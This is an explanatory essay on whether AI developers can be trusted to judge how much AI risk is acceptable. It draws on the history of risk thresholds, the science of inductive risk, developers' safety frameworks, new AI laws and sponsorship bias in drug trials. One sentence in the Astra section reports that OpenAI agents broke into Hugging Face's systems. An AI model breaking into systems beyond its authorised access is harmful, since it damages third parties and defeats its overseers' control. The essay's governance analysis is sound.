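# Can research on acceptable AI risk be trusted when AI developers produce or pay for it?

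## What is research on acceptable risk, and why does it matter who pays for it?

Research on acceptable risk is the study of how much danger people should tolerate from a technology in exchange for its benefits. Engineers, toxicologists, economists and philosophers have studied this since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly for nuclear plants, dams, chemicals and medicines. Regulators draw on their work when deciding whether a reactor may run or a drug may be sold. In the 2020s the question came up for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which could help criminals attack computer networks or terrorists obtain biological weapons, and might at some point escape human control.

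AI developers write, fund or host much of the research on how much AI risk is acceptable. They also stand to gain or lose from the answer, since a finding that a model is too dangerous to release can keep its developer from selling it. This should worry readers more when the research leaves more to the researchers' judgement.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. An acceptability judgement is the decision that an estimated risk is low enough to go ahead. People often confuse the two, and the example of a dam shows why they should be kept separate.

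Suppose an old dam stands above a town. Engineers work out how it could fail, how likely it is to fail each year and how many people downstream would die. If they find a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a collapse that would kill 200 people, the risk is 0.02 expected deaths a year. To decide whether to rebuild the spillway, drain the reservoir or do nothing, the owner needs more than this assessment. Somebody also has to set a limit on the risk. According to *Risk Evaluation for Dam Break*, a guide by the consultancy SRK, the US Army Corps of Engineers treats anything above 0.01 expected deaths a year as unacceptable except in exceptional circumstances. This dam exceeds that limit, but it would have met it if the engineers had put the yearly chance of collapse at 1 in 25,000, because the risk would then have been 0.008 expected deaths a year.

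Some agencies don't base decisions on the risk estimate alone. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages federal dams in the western states, began using quantitative risk analysis in the mid-1990s. Its *Public Protection Guidelines Rationale* describes the analysis as support for decisions, useful among other things for finding the repairs that reduce public risk most per dollar.

A limit like the Corps' is a risk threshold, a stated level of risk above which an activity is not acceptable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) collected examples from other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly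 acceptable" below 1 in a million. They found that AI companies had no comparable figures and instead set limits on what a model can do.

Whoever picks such a number has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safety measures should count, and choose how to handle uncertainty about all of these. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting the number beforehand makes it harder for a company to talk itself into a higher one when a launch is near. They also note that a fixed limit can give a company a reason to produce low estimates. The dam's owner, for example, cannot change the 0.01 but can still hope for engineers who will arrive at an estimate of 1 in 25,000.

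### Three ways of judging acceptability

*Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is the classic survey of how people make these judgements. It sorts the methods into formal analysis, comparison with the past (or "bootstrapping") and professional judgement. The book version, *Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1984), keeps the same division and opens with a chapter titled "How safe is safe enough?"

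In formal analysis, most familiar as cost-benefit analysis, the analyst lists the options, assigns probabilities and values to their consequences, and calculates which option is best. For example, a new spillway might cost $50 million and remove all risk from the dam for 50 years. At 0.02 expected deaths a year, it would save one life. Leaving property aside, the spillway is worth building only if a life is worth more than $50 million, so an analyst who uses a figure of $10 million will advise against it. The dam then passes a cost-benefit test but fails the Corps' threshold, without any disagreement about the engineering. The analyst makes value judgements in choosing a dollar value for a life and in choosing which consequences to count.

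Bootstrapping treats a new risk as acceptable if it is no greater than risks people have long lived with, such as driving or living below a dam. An AI developer reasons this way when it defends a new model as no more dangerous than rivals' models already on the market. The method assumes that people approved of those earlier risks, but they may not have known about them or had any choice. Somebody also has to choose which earlier risk to use for comparison, and a dam will look safer compared with motorcycling than with other dams.

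In the professional judgement approach, technical experts decide which risks are acceptable, as a doctor does when deciding that a drug's side effects are worth bearing. The value judgement is hardest to find in this approach because it lies in the expert's own sense of what is good enough, which the expert seldom has to write down. Training, colleagues and clients all shape that sense.

Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that there is no value-free method for choosing between risky options, and that no single number expresses the acceptable risk for a society. The thresholds for aircraft and reactors do not contradict this, since a regulator set each one for a single industry. Fischhoff and colleagues also argued that each method favours particular interests and solutions, which makes the choice of method "a political decision". They thought that the way someone defines the problem often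 settles the answer. A study that compares releasing a model with and without an extra safeguard has already left out the option of not building it.

They still urged people to try to separate questions of fact from questions of value, because trying makes debates much clearer. But they warned that separating them completely is often impossible. If it were possible, a developer's staff could estimate the risk, a public body could set the limit, and who paid for the estimate would matter much less.

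### How much evidence is enough?

The best-known argument against separating science from value judgments comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of some poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

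Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, after Carl Hempel's name for the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Hempel treated the rules for acceptance as a kind of decision rule. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence, that a product is dangerous. Let *L* be the harm from calling it safe when it is dangerous, and *F* the harm from calling it dangerous when it is safe. An analyst who wants the lowest expected harm should call the product safe only if *pL* is less than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, if *p* is less than *F*/(*F* + *L*). An analyst who thinks a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm will need *p* to be below 1%, while one who thinks it is 9 times as bad will accept anything below 10%. If *p* is 5% on the evidence they share, they will report opposite conclusions without either saying anything false.

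Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid the problem by reporting the 5% and leaving the conclusion to somebody else. Reporting a probability, he said, means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, which raises the same problem one step earlier. This answer is rather hasty. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, then rebuilds it for scientists who advise policy makers, with a more general account of the form in which they must communicate their results.

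A more practical answer comes from how the 5% was produced. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas examines the choices made in research on dioxins, a family of toxic industrial pollutants. Toxicologists dose rats for two years and count the tumours. They must first choose a level of statistical significance, meaning how large a difference between dosed and undosed rats they will treat as real. A strict level produces fewer false positives (harm reported where there is none) but more false negatives (real harm missed). False positives lead to needless regulation, which costs industry money, while false negatives lead to weak regulation, which harms public health. A larger study would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million. With the usual 50 rats in a group, a dose that causes cancer in one extra animal in a hundred will go unnoticed.

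Researchers then have to interpret what they see under the microscope. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published the first long-term cancer study of dioxins, and American regulators relied on it for years. Pathologists examined the study's slides of female rat livers at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 at the request of the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review could not agree, so they voted, and four votes out of seven counted as a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 review.

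This does not prove that the paper industry bought a result, and Douglas accuses nobody. Pathologists had revised their categories for rat liver damage in the 1980s, which prompted the new reading. Her case does show how much latitude an honest expert has. A pathologist who classes every borderline growth as harmless will raise few false alarms and miss some cancers, and one who classes them all as cancerous will do the reverse. The usual remedy, hiding from the pathologists which rats got which dose, could not fully work here because most of the borderline growths were in the livers of heavily dosed rats, and those livers showed other signs of poisoning that any pathologist would recognise.

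Some philosophers still think scientists should leave it to the people who use their results to weigh the consequences of error. Douglas replies that those people never hear about most of these choices, so they cannot weigh them. In 2019, Brian MacGillivray rejected the argument from inductive risk as applied to risk assessment. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (2019), Hicks, Magnus and Wright conceded that his criticisms work against some versions of the argument, but maintained that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

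Who pays for the research matters whether or not values ought to enter it, because somebody makes these choices and a reader of the final figure cannot see them. Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but not to replace evidence, as when people see a thing because they want to see it. An outsider can find it very hard to tell which has happened. If an AI developer's analyst wrongly calls a model dangerous, the developer bears most of the loss, through delay and lost sales, but if the analyst wrongly calls it safe, much of the harm falls on people outside the company. An analyst who weighs the two errors by their effect on the employer will set *L* too low, possibly in complete good faith.

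### Conflict of interest as a situation

The term "conflict of interest" describes that possibility. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for American medicine, defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about a primary one. The primary interest might be sound research or the welfare of patients. The secondary interest might be money, promotion, fame or the wish to help a friend. The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest actually influences anyone's judgement. A safety researcher who owns shares in the AI company whose model is under study has a conflict of interest before reaching any conclusion, and still has it if every conclusion turns out to be right.

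The National Academies call identifying a conflict of interest a judgement about the situation, not the professional in it, so pointing one out does not accuse anyone. Most secondary interests are legitimate, and policies focus on money mainly because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or friendship.

People in this position often ask to be judged by their record or the quality of their work, not by their finances. But outsiders can rarely establish motives, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Many of the people a decision affects cannot judge the quality of the work, and those who can may only manage it after the damage is done. The National Academies add that many research decisions are close calls, with plausible reasons on either side. The borderline liver slides are an example. In such cases a reader has little to go on except whether the person deciding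 was in a position to be trusted.

### Four parts of independence

People usually call research free of such conflicts "independent," but the word covers four properties, and a study can have some without the others.

| Part | What to ask | How it can be missing while the others are present |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Who pays for the work and for the researchers' living? | A university team picks its own methods and publishes what it likes, but hopes the developer will renew its grant. |
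| Organisation | Who hires, promotes and dismisses the researchers? | A safety team has a secure budget and full access, but reports to the executive in charge of product launches. |
| Editorial control | Who has the final say over the conclusions and over publication? | An outside tester takes no fee, but has signed an agreement that lets the developer hold back findings. |
| Access to data | Who decides what the researchers can see? | A publicly funded institute answers to nobody in the industry, but tests only the version of the model that the developer supplies. |

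The pathologists who read the rat liver slides in 1990 had full access to the evidence, since they worked from Dow's own slides, but an industry with a stake in the answer funded the work. An academic who studies an AI model through its public website may have no financial tie but very little evidence to examine.

This last problem is the strongest reason for wanting insiders to do the research. A developer has a model before anyone else, holds the records of how it was trained and how customers use it, and employs many of the people who know best how to test what it can do. Without any of this, even an entirely independent outsider can be wrong. The dioxin case also supports the point. Regulators relied for years on a study by a chemical company's own toxicologists, and both the government and the paper industry went back to it.

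The argument supports insiders' estimates of risk much better than it supports the limits they set. Knowing how a model behaves does not give a developer's staff any special right to decide how much danger other people should live with, and Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds. But the estimates also involve choices about which kind of error to risk, and outsiders need the developer's data to check those choices.

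## Who decides how much AI risk is acceptable today?

AI developers decide for themselves how much risk from their most capable models is acceptable. Rules in the European Union, California and New York require, or will soon require, developers to explain how they decide, but let them choose the level of risk.

Developers publish these explanations in safety frameworks, policies that set out how they assess severe risks and what they do about them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed such policies in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one and describes the purpose as keeping risks "at an acceptable level." The frameworks are much clearer about which dangers they cover than about what "acceptable" means.

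### What three leading developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy, while its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal duties in California and the EU. None of the three companies states a maximum probability of harm that it will accept.

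| Developer | How it words the limit | Who signs off | What must support the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Benefits to the world must justify the risks | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Google DeepMind | Safeguards must bring the remaining risk "to an acceptable level" | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | An assessment of the remaining risk, with a safety case for the most dangerous capabilities |
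| OpenAI | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | A Capabilities Report and, where a model crosses a threshold, a Safeguards Report |

Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels." According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance think tank GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace. It now publishes recommendations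 for the whole industry but states that it cannot commit to following them alone. It still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

In each Risk Report, Anthropic assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. This is a kind of cost-benefit analysis, but Anthropic does not have to put a number on the risk or the benefits. Its experts draft the report and their colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, then make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors, normally hear of the decision afterwards.

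They must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. A stricter check makes sense here because if every developer relies on this argument, each can call its own contribution small while the total risk keeps growing.

Google DeepMind treats a model as acceptable if it reaches none of the dangerous capability levels in the framework. If a model reaches one, the company must judge that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. This is circular, but the company lists what it will consider: how well the safeguards work, how widely it will offer the model, how often people have attempted such misuse, and whether other companies' models have similar abilities and weaker protection. At the highest levels, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument from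 evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For misuse, this test applies before outside release but not to further development inside the company.

Google DeepMind says that its assessments involve "some level of subjective analysis" and that it is "balancing safety with innovation." In a table of security levels, it accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but concludes that the benefits of stronger protection than it recommends would probably not justify the harm to innovation. That may be right, but it is a judgement about acceptable risk, and readers cannot find out how much risk the company is accepting for how much innovation, or who made that decision. The governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews without naming a person or committee. *Google DeepMind's Frontier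 Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls that section "thin."

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. It does not say what chance of such a harm would be too high, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse. The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. Senior leadership can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

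In its legal document, OpenAI uses a much lower severity threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels," and to write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what could undermine that justification. OpenAI says it estimates both the probability and the severity of several kinds of harm, so it could in principle state a limit on the probability.

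### A threshold in use

OpenAI's arrangements faced a test in the summer of 2026. Its Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI had to halt its development until the company had specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

On August 7, OpenAI concluded that a model called Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI agents had also recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, described a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security, and much of the rest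 remained paused until it could meet the same standard. OpenAI said it would revise the framework, so the promised update had not come first. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation.

The episode counts in favour of voluntary frameworks, because OpenAI accepted delay and what it called "great cost" although no law required it to. The same company also set the threshold, judged whether Astra had crossed it, chose the new safeguards and decided which work met them.

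OpenAI has since put more weight on what happens before release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, arranges the company's safeguards by stage. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated computing environments. When its own staff use a model, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. On release, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

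All these decisions depend on the people who prepare the evidence, and a company can reorganise their teams. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Astra and similar models might cross capability thresholds, which are stated abilities that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. For example, OpenAI rates a model's biology capability as High if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Testers can look for such an ability by giving the model relevant laboratory problems. A risk threshold would instead limit the chance of the harm itself.

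Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung describe how a risk threshold might be worded: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a model to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate these likelihoods reliably. They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions. They think risk thresholds should play a more direct part if the estimates improve.

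For example, suppose the limit is that a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills over a thousand people. Suppose also that analysts expect ten groups a year to try, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of success without AI. The model may then add at most 1 in 100,000 to each group's chance, which doubles it. Biologists would work out what kind of help could double a group's chance, perhaps helping beginners fix failed laboratory steps, and the developer would set its capability threshold below that level of help.

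Every step involves judgement. If the analysts expected two groups a year instead of ten, the developer could accept a much more helpful model under the same limit, one that raised each group's chance sixfold. But outsiders could see that assumption and dispute it. With only a capability threshold, they cannot tell how many attackers the developer assumed or what chance of disaster it would accept.

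This matters when a developer moves a threshold. Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research in both April and July 2026. Under the July version, AI tools do not cross the threshold if they make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays constant because other sources of progress are slowing down. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might simply continue, and it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." The reasoning is plausible, but without a stated level of risk, nobody outside the company can check whether the new threshold is as cautious as the old one.

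AI companies generally do not state what level of risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern this process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is willing to accept.

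These grades measure what companies wrote down, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than on paper. The criteria also reward numerical limits, so a developer that thinks such numbers are meaningless for AI will score badly however well it argues the point. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both revised their frameworks since the study came out in December 2025, but neither has added a numerical limit.

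### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. A developer can show that it complies by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, signatories must describe and justify how they determine whether these risks are acceptable. For each main risk, they define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and may add estimates of the risk itself. There must be at least one tier that the model has not reached. Signatories must also leave a safety margin and explain how they use the tiers to decide whether the risks are acceptable.

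The Code thus requires a method but lets the developer choose the acceptable level of risk. OpenAI's legal document, for example, sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. The top tier for cyberattacks closely matches the Critical level that OpenAI had already written for itself. For harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no tiers. The EU's AI Office can challenge a weak justification, which gives a public body some say, but it has no official figure to hold the developer to.

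California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. To count as catastrophic under the law, a risk must be "foreseeable and material" and involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't set a probability at which a developer must hold back a model, but the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. The possibility of fines makes published promises more credible, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

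New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act does not set an acceptable level of risk either. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the deployment of a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Later amendments brought the law closer to California's and removed the ban. The ban set no numerical limit on risk, but it would have let the state's attorney general and the courts decide that a developer had accepted too much risk.

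### Who sets the level in other industries

Public agencies set the acceptable level of risk in nuclear power and aviation. In Britain, government regulators set the limits for reactors. In the US, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a safety goal in 1986 that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from all other accidents. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets the limit for catastrophic failures in airliners, while the manufacturer does much of the analysis to show that an aircraft meets it.

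That division of labour can fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* that Boeing had classed an unintended activation of this software as a "major" failure because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly. Because of Boeing's own assumption, the software had to meet only the public limit for major failures, which is far looser than the limit for catastrophic ones.

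Public control of food varies more. In the EU, the European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks of an additive, and the European Commission and member states decide whether to allow it. Assessors commonly take the highest dose that does not harm animals and divide it by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake for people. In the United States, however, companies have long been able to declare an ingredient "generally recognized as safe" themselves. *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner and colleagues, 2013) examined 451 such decisions that companies had voluntarily sent to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In every case, the people who judged the ingredient safe worked for the manufacturer or a consulting firm it had hired, or sat on a panel that one of the two had picked. Letting companies declare their own ingredients safe is the closest of these arrangements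 to the one for AI.

A public body can decide how much risk is acceptable without setting a numerical threshold. The FDA weighs the benefits and risks of each drug, and it accepts dangerous side effects in a cancer drug that it would not accept in a headache pill. The manufacturer designs and pays for most of the trials, but the FDA decides whether to approve the drug. Anthropic also compares risks with benefits, but it decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable.

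### Should developers or public bodies decide?

Developers have a good claim to decide while the science is this young. They see new abilities first and can act quickly. When OpenAI concluded on August 7 that Astra might be Critical, it added a requirement to monitor all use of the model with tools, and few regulators could have assessed the evidence and issued an order that fast. Reactor and aircraft limits rest on decades of operating experience, but a probability written into AI law might stay in force after the assumptions behind it no longer hold. The early frameworks also gave legislators a starting point. According to GovAI, laws including those of California, New York and the EU built on them.

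Regulators have biases too. The public blames an agency far more for approving a dangerous product than for rejecting a beneficial one. In Rudner's terms, an official may therefore give too much weight to the error of wrongly calling a model safe, while a developer's analyst may give it too little.

One reason for public bodies to decide is that most of the people whom an AI-assisted attack would kill or injure have no say in choosing a company's chief executive, but can vote for the governments that appoint regulators. Competition is another reason, and Anthropic provides the evidence for it. If a company cannot keep to an absolute limit because its rivals might not, someone with authority over all of them has to set it. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to determine which safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part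 II*, from October 2026, asks governments to enact safety and security requirements and to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before release.

Because developers can act quickly and learn of risks early, it makes sense for them to run the tests and respond in an emergency, but these advantages don't justify letting them set the limit on risk. Uncertainty about the risk estimates doesn't justify it either, since the FDA decides what risk is acceptable without a single numerical limit. A government could set a rough risk threshold and require developers to justify their capability thresholds against it. This would put Koessler and colleagues' proposal into practice, with a public body taking the first step.

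Such a body would need enough expertise and access to notice a mistake like Boeing's, and outside evaluators of AI developers do not always have either. It would also need protection from the companies it regulates. Chemical manufacturers, for example, have influenced the exposure limits that public agencies adopt.

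## What do drug and device trials show about sponsorship?

Medicine has the best evidence on sponsorship bias, a systematic tilt of results or conclusions towards the funder's interests. Companies, governments and universities often test similar treatments in similar ways, and most published reports name the funder, so researchers can sort trials by funder and compare the results. They have made hundreds of these comparisons since the mid-1990s. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the papers in one review alone cover more than 8,000 trials. Trials funded by a manufacturer favour its product more often than other trials do. These trials score at least as well on the usual measures of quality, so the tilt is hard to spot in any single paper.

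### How big the difference is

That review is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and four colleagues published in 2017 through Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The reviewers found 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding, and pooled the figures where they could. They expressed the differences as relative risks. A relative risk is the share of sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it, so 1 means no difference.

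| Feature of the study | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

*The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* (2022) examined 157 trials of biologics, which are drugs made from living cells or organisms. Among trials without industry funding, 67% found a statistically significant benefit on their main outcome. If independent studies favour a product at that rate, the first figure, a relative risk of 1.27, implies that about 85 of every 100 sponsored studies will do so, with a confidence interval of 78 to 92. The share among the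 industry-funded biologics trials was also 85%. A reader of 100 sponsored studies can therefore expect about 18 more favourable results than independent funding would have produced, but can't tell from these figures which 18 they are or whether they are wrong.

A trial's results are measurements, such as how many patients recovered. Its conclusion is the authors' judgement, often that a drug is "safe and effective," which partly means they think the side effects are worth bearing. Conclusions matched results less often in sponsored papers than in independent ones. If they matched in 90 of every 100 independent papers, they would match in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. This estimate rests on six papers, and the true difference may be small, because the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio is close to 1, which would mean no difference.

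The evidence on harms matters most for questions of risk, but it is the weakest. The Cochrane reviewers rated it as very low in quality, compared with moderate for efficacy results and low for conclusions. They describe the harms results of sponsored and other studies as similar, but the confidence interval runs from about a third less likely to favour the product to almost three times as likely. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that an earlier version of the review, based on 48 papers, found that sponsored studies were less likely to find harms. The newer estimate is too imprecise to confirm or rule out that finding. The reviewers found no difference between drugs and devices, but only four papers let them compare the two.

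### Why quality checks miss the tilt

Medical reviewers use a standard list of questions to judge whether a trial's methods could have distorted its results. They ask whether the trial assigned patients to treatments at random, whether staff could guess the next patient's treatment in advance, whether patients and doctors knew who was taking the real drug, whether many patients dropped out, and whether the researchers left out some of the outcomes they had measured.

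Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of these questions. Sponsored studies were 1.25 times as likely to do well on blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who gets which treatment. This is not surprising, because companies can pay for matching dummy pills and have to satisfy regulators. The reviewers concluded that the standard checks could not explain the industry's more favourable results.

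Reviewers use the checks to judge whether a trial gave a fair answer to its own question, not whether the company chose a question likely to produce a favorable answer or ran other trials that nobody outside has seen. The checks cover missing outcomes, but a reviewer who has only the published article may not know what the researchers planned to measure. An AI developer's safety test could pass a similar inspection even if it compared the new model with a badly protected rival.

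### Comparators, doses and patients

A company planning a trial decides what to test its drug against. A low dose of an older drug will make the new drug look more effective, while a high dose will make the new drug's side effects look milder. Testing against placebo avoids comparison with the older drug altogether. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024), a study of psychiatric drugs, found that sponsors tended to test their drugs against weaker competitors. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, asks authors to describe the funder's exact role, partly to help readers judge the choice of comparator.

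Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in adolescents, shows how much a drug's apparent safety can depend on the comparator. The manufacturer, SmithKline Beecham, ran the trial in the 1990s and compared paroxetine with both placebo and an older antidepressant, imipramine. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015), a reanalysis of the data, describes the imipramine dose as high. During the eight weeks of treatment, 31 of the 95 patients on imipramine left the trial because of adverse events, compared with 13 of the 93 on paroxetine and 6 of the 87 on placebo. Paroxetine's dropout rate was less than half of imipramine's but about twice that of placebo. Without the placebo group, paroxetine would have looked like the safe choice. These results do not show that the company chose the imipramine dose to make paroxetine look safer.

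The choice of patients can matter as much. Oostrom recounts a dispute over the herbal remedy St John's wort. In 1996, a review without industry sponsorship found it more effective than placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that found it ineffective for major depression. The trial's researchers criticised the earlier research for giving too low a dose of standard antidepressants. Critics replied that the trial's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's strongest advocates did not claim it worked for such patients. Both findings could be correct, but Pfizer would have benefited from a headline saying that St John's wort does not work.

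### Unpublished antidepressant trials

A company can also run a fair trial and then not publish it because the result is unfavorable. This is usually hard to detect, but to get a drug approved in the United States, a company must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the FDA, whatever the results. Researchers can find the unpublished ones by comparing the FDA's file with the medical journals.

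In 2008, a group led by the psychiatrist Erick Turner compared the FDA's judgments of trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals published about them. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. The first study covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published all but one of those, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. Of the trials that the FDA had not judged positive, only 11% appeared in a journal with a conclusion that matched the FDA's. The rest went unpublished or appeared in articles that conveyed a positive result.

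This made the drugs look better than they were. In the journals, their average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers combine results from different depression scales. In the FDA's file, the drugs still beat placebo, but by 0.31, so the published figure was about a third too high. Companies also varied widely in how much they held back. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that all the trials of fluoxetine (Prozac) were published, but 60% of the sertraline (Zoloft) trials and 67% of the bupropion trials were not.

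Journals reported trials of the newer drugs, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, more accurately. They published all 15 positive trials and accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative ones. Six of the other eight were never published. The remaining two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared in a single article that pooled their data and handled dropouts differently than originally planned. The article led with a significant benefit, but when Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials by the planned method, the benefit was not significant. Across the four drugs, the inflation shrank to 0.05, and it disappeared when they counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Turner and colleagues credit much of the improvement to policy changes such as compulsory trial registration, but note that bad publicity and lawsuits may also have helped.

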